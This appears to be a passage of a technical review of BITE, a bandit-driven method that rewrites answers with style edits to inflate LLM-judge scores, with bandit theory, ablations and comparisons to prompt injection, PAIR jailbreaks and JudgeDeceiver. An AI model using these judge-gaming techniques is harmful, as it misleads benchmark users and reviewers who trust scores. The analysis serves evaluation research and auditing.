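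Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that a single badly modelled arm can make a linear bandit algorithm keep choosing worse arms however long it runs. The result applies to any algorithm whose regret grows no faster than *d*√*T* (up to logarithms) when rewards are perfectly linear. For every such algorithm, there is a problem in which only one arm departs from the linear model and the regret grows in proportion to *T*.

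The proof starts with about √*T* arms whose rewards all depend on the same *d* coefficients. To keep its regret near √*T*, the algorithm can choose inferior arms only about √*T* times in total. At least one of these arms is therefore tried only a few times, however long the search runs. If that arm's reward is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm has almost no data on the arm, so it behaves nearly as before and misses the improvement.

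An algorithm can neglect an arm like this because the shared coefficients let it estimate the arm's reward from the results of other arms. BITE has separate coefficients for each edit, so it doesn't estimate one edit's reward from the results of others. It also has only eight edits, few enough to try each one three times.

Ghosh and colleagues also showed that two arms are enough to cause the problem if they share a coefficient. In their example, the model predicts a reward of θ for the first arm and 2θ for the second. Suppose the true averages are −2 and −1, so the second arm is better. Any value of θ that roughly fits these rewards is negative, so the model always predicts a bigger loss for the second arm. More data makes the algorithm more confident in this prediction but doesn't correct it. With a separate coefficient for each arm, the algorithm would soon learn both averages.

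A wrong model can also be harmless. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example in which two arms have rewards of 20 and 18, but the model assumes that the first reward is three times the second. Even the best version of this model is wrong by 8.5 for at least one arm, more than four times the gap between the two rewards. But the model ranks the first arm higher whatever mix of data it is fitted to, and the algorithm needs only that ranking to choose correctly. If we swap the two rewards, the same model always leads to the wrong choice.

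Banerjee and Gopalan gave a general test for whether LinUCB still works when the reward is not linear. The test is whether every linear model fitted exactly to *d* arms with linearly independent features ranks the truly best arm first. If so, the regret of ordinary LinUCB grows only with √*T*, however large the linear model's errors are. They extended the result to contextual bandits.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) likewise allows larger errors where they do less harm. The permitted error for each option is proportional to its gap from the best option, so the prediction for the best option must be exact. LinUCB again keeps its √*T* regret, but only if the errors are at most a fraction of order 1/(*d*√(ln *T*)) of the gaps. With BITE's 3,072 joint dimensions, and ignoring constants, the prediction for an edit three points worse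 than the best would have to be accurate to within a thousandth of a point.

Zhang and colleagues compared the largest error with the gap Δ between the best arm and the next best. If the largest error is below roughly Δ/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, the total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the search runs. Above that level, some problems cannot be learned efficiently. For 3,072 dimensions and a gap of one point, the threshold is about 0.02 points, and the theorem's constants lower it further.

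Their algorithm achieves this by learning only from rounds with high uncertainty, so that small errors can't build up over thousands of similar rounds. In a 25-round search, the algorithm would discard no rounds, because no edit gets enough tries for its uncertainty to fall below the cut-off.

### One search or many questions

These thresholds describe worst-case problems with a given number of dimensions. A single BITE search is much easier because its context barely changes. If the context were the same vector *x* of length 1 in every round, we could set each edit's coefficients to its average reward times *x*. The linear model would then reproduce all eight averages exactly, however the judge worked, so ζ would be zero.

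The linear model can also hold when the context changes. A search has at most 25 different contexts, while each edit has 384 coefficients, so if the context vectors are linearly independent, some choice of coefficients fits every expected reward exactly. The only drawback is that the coefficient vectors may need to be longer. For example, if two contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.91, the shortest coefficient vector for an edit that gains a point in one and loses a point in the other has length 4.7, compared with 1.0 for an edit that gains a point in both. This raises *S*, but *S* is a small part of an exploration weight near 100.

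The main problem in a single search is therefore the shortage of data, not non-linearity, since a model flexible enough to fit any 25 results can learn little from them. Some errors would also remain whatever function of the context the model used, because the context leaves out the end of a long answer, the edits already made and the noise in the parent's score.

The theory favours a bandit without context here. Ghosh and colleagues explain that linear bandits are attractive when there are many more arms than dimensions, as in news recommendation, with hundreds of dimensions and a hundred or a thousand times as many articles. BITE has 384 dimensions and eight arms, one for each edit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound for a simple UCB method is √(*KT*), or about 14 for a single search, while the first part of BITE's bound, *dK*√*T*, is about 15,000. The simple method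 also does not assume linearity, although it does assume that each edit's average reward stays the same.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend ignoring the context when a problem is far from linear. Their algorithm first tests for linearity and then chooses between a linear bandit and UCB. The test needs at least one more arm than there are dimensions, so it wouldn't work with BITE's eight edits.

Linearity would matter much more if BITE kept its estimates from one question to the next. Suppose a judge adds a point for markdown in answers about cooking and in answers about chemistry, but takes off a point in answers about food chemistry. Suppose too that the food chemistry vector lies halfway between the other two, which are at right angles, and that no other edit has any effect. Any linear model that predicts a gain for both cooking and chemistry must also predict one for food chemistry. Fitted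 to equal numbers of all three, the model predicts gains of 0.15 points for cooking, 0.15 for chemistry and 0.21 for food chemistry. LinUCB would eventually settle on markdown for all three topics and lose a point on every food chemistry answer. Separate coefficients for each edit don't help, because the same edit has opposite effects on different questions.

The published theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case. Even with a perfect linear model, the tighter version of its bound on the loss over the 10,000 rounds of 400 searches is about 1.3 million points, while the most a search could lose is 80,000.

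### Linear directions inside a judge

Some evidence suggests that judges' preferences have a linear structure, though in a place BITE has no access to. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges with seven kinds of cue, such as extra length, an added citation, a claim of careful revision or a note about what other reviewers thought. In three open-weight models, they also compared the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text) for an answer with and without each cue.

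Each kind of cue moved the activations in a characteristic way, which three to five directions were enough to describe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. When Xu and colleagues added such a direction to the activations for an unedited answer, the judge changed its score as if the cue were present. When they subtracted it from the activations for an answer with the cue, the score returned close to the original. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

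A linear combination of these directions also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used in training, it reached an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A language model that saw only the text reached about 0.63. A non-linear predictor did better than the linear one on the benchmarks used in training but worse on the new ones, where its AUC was 0.75.

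This is encouraging for linear models that can read the judge's activations. BITE reads embeddings from a different network, which learned to ignore much of the style. A feature that is linear in the judge's activations may not be linear in those embeddings, or may be missing from them. Xu and colleagues also read the activations after adding the cue, whereas BITE has to choose an edit before the new text exists. Their text-only predictor did poorly, but it wasn't a linear model on embeddings, so its result doesn't show whether such a model would work. A direct test would be to check whether the embeddings predict the score changes in BITE's own logs better than each edit's average change does.

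The same study suggests that context may add little when choosing among flattering cues. Xu and colleagues reported how each cue changed the scores from Llama-3.1-8B on nine benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical questions. Among the flattering cues, the claim of careful revision raised scores the most on all nine, by between 0.41 and 1.15 points. A bandit without context could therefore select the best flattering cue for every benchmark by always choosing this one.

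The other six flattering cues had much smaller effects, and the best of them varied by benchmark. Always adding scholarly wording would have gained 0.17 points on average, while choosing the best of the six for each benchmark would have gained 0.20, so knowing the type of question would have added only about 0.03 points for this judge. Individual questions may differ more than these averages do, and BITE uses a different set of edits.

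### Kernel and neural bandits

A kernel bandit is more flexible because it doesn't assume that the reward is linear. It predicts an edit's reward from that edit's earlier results in similar contexts, and a function called a kernel determines how quickly a result's influence falls as the contexts become less similar. Under a common choice, the Gaussian kernel with a width of 1, two contexts whose cosine similarity is 0.91 have a kernel similarity of 0.914. In a single BITE search, this bandit would make almost the same choices as LinUCB.

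A narrower kernel can learn finer distinctions, but it needs more data. With a width of 0.3, the similarity between the same two contexts falls to 0.37. If the exploration weight is 1, an edit that gained nothing on its only try would then have an index of 0.97, compared with 1.00 for an untried edit, so the search would learn almost nothing from the failure. Kernel bandits can be misspecified too. Liu and colleagues cite Bogunovic and Krause (2021), who showed that in the worst case an error of ε still leads to regret proportional to ε*T*.

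A neural bandit trains a small network to predict the rewards, and usually needs even more queries. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran theirs for 10,000 trials per experiment, after reducing each text embedding from 768 dimensions to 10.

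## When earlier edits change what later edits earn

BITE's rewards aren't stationary even if the judge never changes, because each edit alters the text that later edits start from. LinUCB is also designed to maximize total reward, which poorly suits a tester who wants the single best version.

### Repeats, ceilings and rounding

Some edits become less effective when repeated. The first markdown edit can add headings and bold type to a plain answer, which leaves little for a second one to change. Other edits may stay effective for longer, since an answer can always be made longer and the citation edit adds a new reference each time. Edits also interfere with one another. Converting an answer to JSON can remove headings that an earlier edit added, so the order of the two edits affects the final text.

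As a score nears the top of the scale, every edit has less room to raise it. In the pointwise AlpacaEval tests of Yang and colleagues, the average score rose from 6.35 to 8.55 out of 9, so the room for improvement fell from 2.65 points to 0.45. An edit that adds nothing late in a search might therefore have worked well at the start.

Rounding can credit a gain to the wrong edit. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is 6.2 before rounding and 6 after, and that lengthening the answer and adding markdown would each raise the unrounded score by 0.2.

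| Order of edits | Before rounding | Reported scores | Reward for first edit | Reward for second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, then markdown | 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 | 6, 6, 7 | 0 | +1 |
| Markdown, then longer | 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 | 6, 6, 7 | 0 | +1 |

The two edits are equally good, but LinUCB credits whichever came second. With a constant context and an exploration weight of 1, the search will therefore repeat that edit and may never return to the first.

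These errors cancel out over many answers. If the scores before rounding are spread evenly, an edit that adds 0.2 raises the reported score by one point one time in five, so its average reward is correct. But in a single search, three independent tries of that edit would all earn nothing about half the time.

The judge prompt that Yang and colleagues used asks for a numeric score but doesn't require a whole number, so a judge that gave decimals would reduce the problem. Pairwise verdicts are coarser than scores, because an edit that narrows the gap to the reference answer without closing it earns no reward. On AlpacaEval, the original answers averaged −0.83 on a scale from −1 to +1, so most of them lost to the reference.

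### Why the context doesn't help

Because the context mostly leaves out style, it gives LinUCB little information about which edits the parent already had. In the rounding example, suppose the search has tried markdown once on the original answer, for no gain, and once on the lengthened version, for a gain of one point, and that the two contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.91, as in the earlier examples. LinUCB then predicts that markdown will gain 0.29 points on the original and 0.37 on the lengthened version, while the true gains are 0 and 1. Both predictions would be 0.33 if the contexts were identical, so the context has made almost no difference.

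### Arms that lose value with use

Several researchers have studied bandits whose arms become less rewarding with use. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) gives the example of an online advertisement that becomes less effective each time the same person sees it. In the paper's model, an arm's average reward depends only on how often the player has used that arm, and it never rises. A player who knew all the averages should always choose the arm with the highest average reward on its next use. This greedy policy is optimal because an arm keeps its value while it is unused.

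The best policy usually switches between arms, so Levine and colleagues measured regret against the best sequence of choices instead of the best single arm. Their algorithm uses each arm a fixed number of times and then compares the arms by their most recent rewards. Its regret grows with *K*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

In one simulation, the first arm's average reward stayed at 0.5, while the second arm's reward was 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. UCB1 did worse than the new algorithm in every comparison over 30,000 rounds. UCB1 averages all past rewards, so even if it had used the second arm in every round, that arm's average would have ended at 0.55, still above the first arm's 0.5. LinUCB also weights old and new rewards equally, so one early success can keep an edit in use after its rewards have fallen.

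Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, reduced the regret to order √(*KT*), again leaving out logarithms. This is the usual rate for arms that never change. Their algorithm, FEWA, first compares the arms' latest rewards, then the averages of their last two, then of their last three, and so on. At each step it discards any arm clearly worse than the best. It then uses the remaining arm it has tried least.

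Neither algorithm would be much use in a 25-round search. If the judge's noise is about one point and no edit gains more than two points on average, Levine and colleagues' recommended settings require four tries of each edit before any comparison, which takes 32 rounds with eight edits. Near the end of the search, FEWA would discard an edit with three tries only if its average were about 6.5 points below the best. Both algorithms would therefore just rotate through the edits. FEWA's regret bound is about 550 points, although even a perfect search could gain at most 50 in this model.

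A later algorithm, RAW-UCB, applies the same idea in a single index. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, define an arm's index as

$$\min_{h \le n}\left(\bar r_h + c_h\right),$$

where *n* is the number of times the player has used the arm, *r̄ₕ* is the average of its last *h* rewards, and *cₕ* is a bonus that shrinks as *h* grows. Suppose an edit gains two points and then nothing, and that the bonus is 1/√*h*. The last reward alone gives 0 + 1 = 1.00 and the average of both gives 1 + 0.71 = 1.71, so the index is 1.00. The earlier success no longer props it up. The bonus in the theory is several times larger, so a user would have to tune it for a short search.

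RAW-UCB works whether arms lose value with use or with time, but Seznec and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret when one problem contains both kinds of decay. Suppose one arm loses value with time and a better arm loses value only with use. The player should start with the worse arm if the better one will run out before the end, and otherwise use only the better one. The player can't know whether the better arm will run out, and any strategy loses an amount proportional to *T* in some such problem.

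BITE doesn't fit either kind of decay exactly. Markdown loses value through its own use, but when it raises the score to 9, edits that the search has never tried lose value too. An edit can also become more valuable, as in the rounding example, which the rotting model assumes never happens. Seznec and colleagues note that no algorithm can match their guarantees once rewards can rise. Finally, an edit's value depends on the current text, so markdown regains its value whenever the search returns to a version without it.

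### Planning several edits ahead

A full sequential decision problem allows for all these effects. It has a state, which must include everything about the past that affects what happens next, and each action produces a reward and a new state. Reinforcement learning algorithms try to find the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. According to Seznec and colleagues, earlier researchers needed this broader framework to model users who tire of repeated recommendations but regain interest after a break.

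The difference matters when a good first edit prevents later gains. Suppose reformatting an answer as JSON raises its score from 6 to 8, but no later edit can raise it further. Lengthening the original answer raises its score only to 7, but adding markdown then raises it to 9. BITE's regret theorem compares each edit only with the others available for the same version, so it counts no loss for starting with JSON, which gives the highest score after one edit. A sequential method would count the one-point loss in the final score.

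Learning such plans takes far more data than a single search provides. If the state recorded only the score and which of the eight edits the text already had, there would be 9 × 256 = 2,304 states and 18,432 combinations of state and edit. Even 400 searches of 25 rounds would provide only 10,000 results. A coarser table could record each edit's average gain for each parent score, separately for texts with and without that edit. It would have 144 entries, so 400 searches would provide about 70 results per entry. This table would capture the effects of score ceilings and repeated edits, but not the dead end in the JSON example.

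### The best score instead of the total

The largest total reward and the best single score can require different choices, even with arms that never change. Suppose every edit starts from the same answer, which has a score of 6. Adding markdown always raises the score to 7. Adding emoji raises it to 9 one time in ten and lowers it to 5 otherwise. If the reward is the change in score, emoji averages −0.6 points, compared with +1 for markdown. An ordinary bandit will settle on markdown and finish with a 7. Using emoji in all 25 rounds would give a best score of 8.78 on average, counting the original 6 if no attempt reaches 9.

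Researchers call this problem the extreme bandit or max *K*-armed bandit. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, define its regret as the expected highest reward from using the best single arm throughout, minus the expected highest reward the algorithm finds. Their algorithm looks for the arm most likely to produce very large values.

In one of their simulations, the arm with the most extreme values gave zero reward 80% of the time and averaged 2.2, while another arm averaged 3. UCB settled on the arm with the higher average, so it did worse than their algorithm. When the same arm had both the highest average and the most extreme values, UCB did well and found that arm sooner than their algorithm did. The choice of objective therefore matters less for BITE if the edits with the best average gains also produce the highest scores.

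*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) showed that the best arm can depend on the time left and the rewards so far, and that a mixture can beat any single arm. The example with markdown and emoji has all three properties. Markdown alone is better for up to three rounds, and emoji alone is better from four rounds on. After the first score of 7, using markdown again doesn't help. Using markdown once and emoji for the other 24 rounds gives an average best score of 8.84, slightly more than emoji alone.

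When rewards have a maximum, the usual extreme regret is of little use for comparing policies. Nishihara and colleagues point out that it shrinks to zero for any policy that keeps trying every arm, because every such policy eventually gets as close to the maximum as the best arm can. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) and *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) therefore assume rewards with no upper limit, which rules out a scale from 1 to 9.

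Nishihara and colleagues instead asked how much longer a policy must run to match always using the best single arm. They proved that for every policy there are problems in which it needs about *K* times as long, however long the search runs. A fixed rotation never needs more than *K* times as long, so no bandit improves on it in the worst case. Their proof uses an endless supply of better and rarer results, which a nine-point scale can't provide.

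A short search can still have the same difficulty. Suppose only one of eight edits can raise the score to 9, with a one-in-ten chance per try, and every other result leaves the score unchanged. Choosing edits at random reaches 9 in about 27% of 25-round searches, while always choosing the right edit reaches it in 93%. A bandit can't close this gap, because it learns nothing until the search has succeeded. It can help only if small gains show which edits are likely to give large ones.

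The closest method for a bounded scale is MaxUCB, which Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, designed for choosing and tuning machine learning models. Its index for an arm is

$$\max(r_1,\dots,r_n) + \left(\frac{\alpha\ln t}{n}\right)^2,$$

where *r*₁ to *rₙ* are the arm's rewards, *t* is the round and α sets the amount of exploration. They found that rewards in their field cluster near each arm's maximum, so a few tries show roughly how good an arm can be. MaxUCB had the best overall ranking on their four benchmarks, while classic UCB and an extreme bandit designed for unlimited rewards ranked worst. Their analysis assumes that the arms don't change over time. On one benchmark, where the best arm sometimes did change, a method that allows for rising rewards had better average performance.

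Judge scores may not cluster in the same way, and 25 rounds are again very few. If we rescale the scores from 0 to 1 and use the recommended α of 0.5, MaxUCB's bonus in round 9 is worth 9.7 points for an edit tried once and 2.4 for one tried twice. MaxUCB would almost certainly try all eight edits twice before trying any a third time, leaving nine rounds for the promising ones.

### What the candidate pool changes

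BITE's candidate pool solves part of the second problem, because a failed edit uses up one round but doesn't lower the final result. But LinUCB still counts the failure as a negative reward, so it will avoid an edit like emoji in the example. A simple change would be to reward only improvements on the best score so far and count everything else as zero. Nishihara and colleagues describe a greedy player who knows the arms' distributions and always picks the largest expected improvement of this kind. In the example, that player uses markdown once and then switches to emoji, which is the best of the three plans above. Most rewards under this change would be zero, though, so the bandit would learn more slowly.

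The pool also helps the search recover from dead ends. After JSON has raised the score to 8, the original answer is still in the pool, and the search can go back and lengthen it. A gain hidden by rounding can also survive, because a version worth 6.4 stays in the pool beside the original until better versions fill it. But the pool holds only three versions, so once three score higher than the original, the search can't return to it. The rule selects versions only by score, so all three can be near-copies of one version, even though Yang and colleagues describe the pool as diverse.

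Drawing the parent at random also makes the rewards harder to interpret. If the answers in the pool score 9, 8 and 6, an edit that always produces an 8 earns −1, 0 or +2, depending only on the parent. To measure what each edit does, an auditor should therefore apply it to the original answer every time instead of relying on the search's estimates.

Random draws also spread the work across versions. In *Bandit Labor Training*, Ozbay and Kamble (2020) study a related problem, in which a platform must use a limited number of training jobs to produce one highly skilled worker. They warn that UCB1 can be "disastrous" because, if all workers learn equally fast, it divides the jobs evenly and nobody becomes highly skilled. They seek the largest running total for any one arm, not the largest single reward, so the result doesn't carry over to BITE's choice of edit. It is more relevant to the choice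 of parent, because gains build up in a version much as skill builds up in a worker. With a full pool, BITE gives the best version only a third of the rounds on average, unless others tie with it. This wastes less than in the training problem, since an improved copy of the best version can replace a weaker one.

A search that picks its edits at random gets the same benefits from the pool.

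## Controlled experiments: how far scores rise and what the bandit adds

Random choice is therefore a good control for the bandit, and Yang and colleagues tested it. BITE raised scores with every judge they tried, but choosing at random from the same edits produced 87% to 98% of BITE's increase, so the bandit accounts for only a small part of the effect.

### Scores before and after

Yang and colleagues tested five judges of the 2025 generation: o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They didn't test newer models, although other researchers have since tried different rewriting methods on some of them. The questions came from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the starting answers for the pointwise tests, and GPT-4o wrote the reference answers for the pairwise ones. After 25 rounds, the average scores had changed as follows:

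| Benchmark | Mode | Scale | Original answer | After BITE | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Pointwise | 1 to 9 | 6.35 | 8.55 | 2.19 |
| AlpacaEval | Pairwise | −1 to +1 | −0.83 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Arena-Hard | Pointwise | 1 to 9 | 6.09 | 8.50 | 2.41 |
| Arena-Hard | Pairwise | −2 to +2 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 1.54 |

In the pairwise tests, answers that had usually lost to the reference now won more often than they lost.

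Scores rose by an average of 2.01 points for Qwen3, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 for Gemini, 1.36 for o3-mini and 1.35 for Llama. These figures seem to combine the pointwise and pairwise tests, which have different scales. In a separate test with Qwen3, BITE raised scores by 2.69 points in pointwise mode and 1.42 in pairwise mode, and the midpoint, 2.06, is close to Qwen3's 2.01 average. The paper's headline figure of 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale therefore probably understates the pointwise effect.

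BITE succeeded on at least 94% of questions in pointwise mode and on 65% to 79% in pairwise mode. Success here meant a gain of at least one point, or a pairwise verdict that changed in the answer's favour. Elsewhere the paper counts any increase as a success. In pairwise mode this looser standard is easier to meet, because a better result in just one of the two orders raises the average. Success rates from different parts of the paper may therefore not be comparable.

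BITE also worked on factual questions, where style should matter least. In pointwise mode it raised scores more on these than on subjective questions, by 2.85 points against 1.85 on AlpacaEval and 3.82 against 2.27 on Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues conclude that style can bias a judge's view of whether an answer is correct. Part of the difference probably comes from lower starting scores. The scale stops at 9, so to gain 3.82 points the factual answers on Arena-Hard must have started at an average of 5.18 or lower, compared with 6.09 for the whole benchmark. Some of those answers may have been wrong. If so, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the judges gave high marks to wrong answers in a new style or the helper model corrected some of them.

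### Comparisons with other attacks

Yang and colleagues compared BITE with five simple attacks, most of them prompt injections, and with three methods adapted from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. BITE raised scores the most on average with all five judges, though its lead was sometimes narrow. With DeepSeek-R1 it gained 1.91 points, while PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model keeps revising its attack on another, gained 1.86 with the same budget of 25 interactions. With Llama, BITE gained 1.35 points and PAIR gained 1.23.

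The comparison with prompt injection favours BITE because each injection got one attempt, whereas BITE returned the best of 25. The most effective injection, which imitates the end of the judge's task and then starts a new one, gained about 1.15 points on average across the five judges. A single generic rewrite gained about 1.0 across the paper's test settings, so with one attempt each, the injection seems to have done at least as well as a rewrite. A fair test would also take the best of 25 injection attempts.

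A further test compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, a white-box attack, meaning that it needs access to the judge's internal parameters. JudgeDeceiver uses them to calculate how to change an inserted piece of text so that the judge prefers the answer. This test used three smaller open models as judges:

| Attack | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeDeceiver, 25 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
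| JudgeDeceiver, 100 steps | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| JudgeDeceiver, 600 steps | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| BITE, 25 rounds | 1.48 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

Yang and colleagues' claim that BITE did better even when JudgeDeceiver used its full 600 steps is true for two of the three judges, but JudgeDeceiver did slightly better on Qwen3-8B. JudgeDeceiver failed completely on the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because JudgeDeceiver tries to control the first words of the judge's response, which for this model aren't the verdict. The comparison shows that BITE can compete with one white-box attack. The paper presents it as a test of the upper bound, but it doesn't measure how close BITE comes to the largest possible lift.

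### Separating the edits, the repetition and the bandit

Comparing BITE with three simpler methods shows where its lift comes from. The first makes a single generic rewrite for clarity and fluency. The second makes the same kind of rewrite in all 25 rounds and uses BITE's candidate pool. The third is a version of BITE that chooses among the eight edits at random instead of using LinUCB. The table gives the average lift of each method.

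| Benchmark and mode | Questions | One rewrite | Repeated rewrites | Random edits | BITE | Random as share of BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | Objective | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 | 96% |
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | Subjective | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 98% |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | Objective | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 92% |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | Subjective | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 92% |
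| Arena-Hard, pointwise | Objective | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 | 97% |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | Subjective | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 96% |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | Objective | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 87% |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | Subjective | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 91% |

In the first row, one rewrite raises the score by 1.38 points. Repeating it and keeping the best versions adds 0.48, replacing the generic rewrite with the eight edits adds 0.87, and replacing random choice with the bandit adds 0.12. Averaged over the eight rows, the single rewrite accounts for about 48% of BITE's lift, repetition and selection for 19%, the eight edits for 26%, and the bandit for 7%.

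A single rewrite produces the largest share of the score increase, and some of that share may be deserved. Yang and colleagues asked the rewriting model to make the answer clearer and more helpful without adding facts. Readers might well prefer the result, and if they do, the judge is right to score it somewhat higher.

Repeated rewriting raises scores more than a single rewrite because later rewrites can build on earlier ones and the search can discard any rewrite that lowers the score. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the highest of 26 noisy scores tends to overstate an answer's true score.

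The eight edits beat repeated rewriting by 0.4 to 0.9 points in seven of the eight rows. On objective Arena-Hard questions in pairwise mode, repeated rewriting scored slightly higher than random edits, at 1.33 against 1.30. The advantage of the eight edits could come from their variety, as Yang and colleagues say, or from how well they were chosen, since the team picked edits that earlier research had found judges favor. The test can't separate these explanations. If judges mainly reward length, for example, lengthening the answer in every round might do nearly as well as using all eight edits.

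The bandit contributes 0.04 to 0.19 points. In pointwise mode, the scale's maximum score limits this contribution, and even a perfect policy could have scored only about half a point higher than random choice on AlpacaEval. The pairwise tests leave more room for improvement, and the bandit accounts for 8% to 13% of the lift there, compared with 2% to 4% in the pointwise tests.

The bandit's gain looks larger when measured as a share of the distance between the score from random choice and the top of the scale. Based on the two tables combined, the bandit covers roughly 11% to 16% of that distance, which still leaves most of the possible improvement unachieved.

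### The case for the bandit

Yang and colleagues argue that the gap over random choice "validates the effectiveness" of LinUCB. BITE has the higher lift in all eight rows of the table. If the two methods were equally good and the rows were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The rows share judges and, in part, questions, so they aren't fully independent, but such a consistent lead suggests that the advantage is real.

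They also compared the two methods' final answers directly. BITE's answer won or tied in 90.9% of comparisons with random choice, and its average advantage was 0.105 points. The first figure doesn't show how often BITE won outright, because it includes ties, which are common when judges use coarse scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that one judge's pointwise scores tied in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

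BITE clearly beats repeated rewriting but usually ties with random choice, according to a rough estimate from its unbeaten rates and average score advantages. Random choice won 9.1% of its comparisons with BITE. If every win was by one point, BITE must have won about 10.5 percentage points more often than it lost, or about 20% of the time. The other 71% would be ties, so random choice would itself be unbeaten in about 80% of comparisons. Against repeated rewriting, BITE was unbeaten in 93.0% of comparisons with an average advantage of 0.393 points, which by the same calculation gives it about 46% wins and 47% ties.

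It also isn't clear that learning produced the advantage. The paper doesn't give the exploration weight, so we can't rule out that BITE used the eight edits almost in rotation. In 25 rounds, a rotation tries each edit at least three times, while about a quarter of random searches would miss at least one edit. Trying the edits about equally often could give BITE a small lead without any learning. Yang and colleagues could check this by adding a fixed rotation to the comparison or reporting how often BITE chose each edit.

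Bandits can add more in other searches. *Red-Bandit* (2025) tests chatbots with different styles of attack. Replacing uniform choice with a bandit raised the success rate from 55.8% to 58.7% with specially trained attack generators and from 38.5% to 50.9% without them. BITE's edits may be like the trained generators, good enough on average that choosing among them matters less.

The bandit is still worth using for a contestant, because it needs no extra score queries and even a tenth of a point may change a ranking. An auditor has less reason to use it, because choosing edits at random raises scores nearly as much and tests the edits more evenly.

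### The peer-review test

On MLR-Bench, a benchmark for AI-generated machine learning research, the bandit made a somewhat larger difference. The table gives average scores from the same five judges.

| Judge | Initial score | Repeated rewrites | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
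| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The lift varied far more between judges than it did on the chatbot benchmarks, from 0.24 points with o3-mini to 2.16 with Gemini. Qwen3 had the largest average lift on the chatbot benchmarks, but its lift here was only 0.49, although its starting score of 6.01 left plenty of room for an increase. A judge's result on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another.

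BITE again raised scores the most with every judge. Random choice achieved 84% to 92% of BITE's increase with four judges and 42% with o3-mini, where BITE's increase was small. The two methods differed by at most 0.32 points, and the difference exceeded the standard deviation of BITE's scores (0.29) only with DeepSeek-R1.

The paper is unclear about whether BITE edited submissions or reviews in this test. The main text discusses authors who inflate the scores of their own submissions, which implies that BITE edited the submissions. But the appendix describes changing the style of "a competent initial review" to get a higher score from the judge. If BITE edited reviews, the test measures how a judge grades reviews and shows little about whether authors could use BITE to get a paper accepted.

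### Judge profiles and transfer

To compare the judges' preferences, Yang and colleagues measured 18 features of each version of an answer, such as its length, formatting and tone. They then fitted a separate linear regression for each judge:

$$\Delta s = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{18}\beta_j\,\Delta f_j + \varepsilon,$$

where Δ*s* is the change in score from the original answer, Δ*f*ⱼ is the change in feature *j*, and ε is the part of the score change that the features don't explain. A positive coefficient βⱼ means that the judge tended to give higher scores to versions with more of that feature, when the other features stayed the same.

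Every judge had positive coefficients for length and italics. Special characters were associated with higher scores from Gemini and Qwen3 but lower scores from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues call each set of coefficients the judge's "vulnerability fingerprint".

These profiles are only a rough guide to what causes scores to change. The data came from the attacks, which kept building on high-scoring versions. Features also change together, since a longer answer usually has more paragraphs and perhaps more formatting, so the regression may attribute one feature's effect to another. The appendix defines ten features, not 18, and does not list italics or special characters separately, which makes two of the main findings hard to check.

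The judges' shared preference for length also weakens the argument for an adaptive search. If length is every judge's strongest preference, a fixed strategy that starts by lengthening the answer, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, would have an early advantage over both BITE and random choice.

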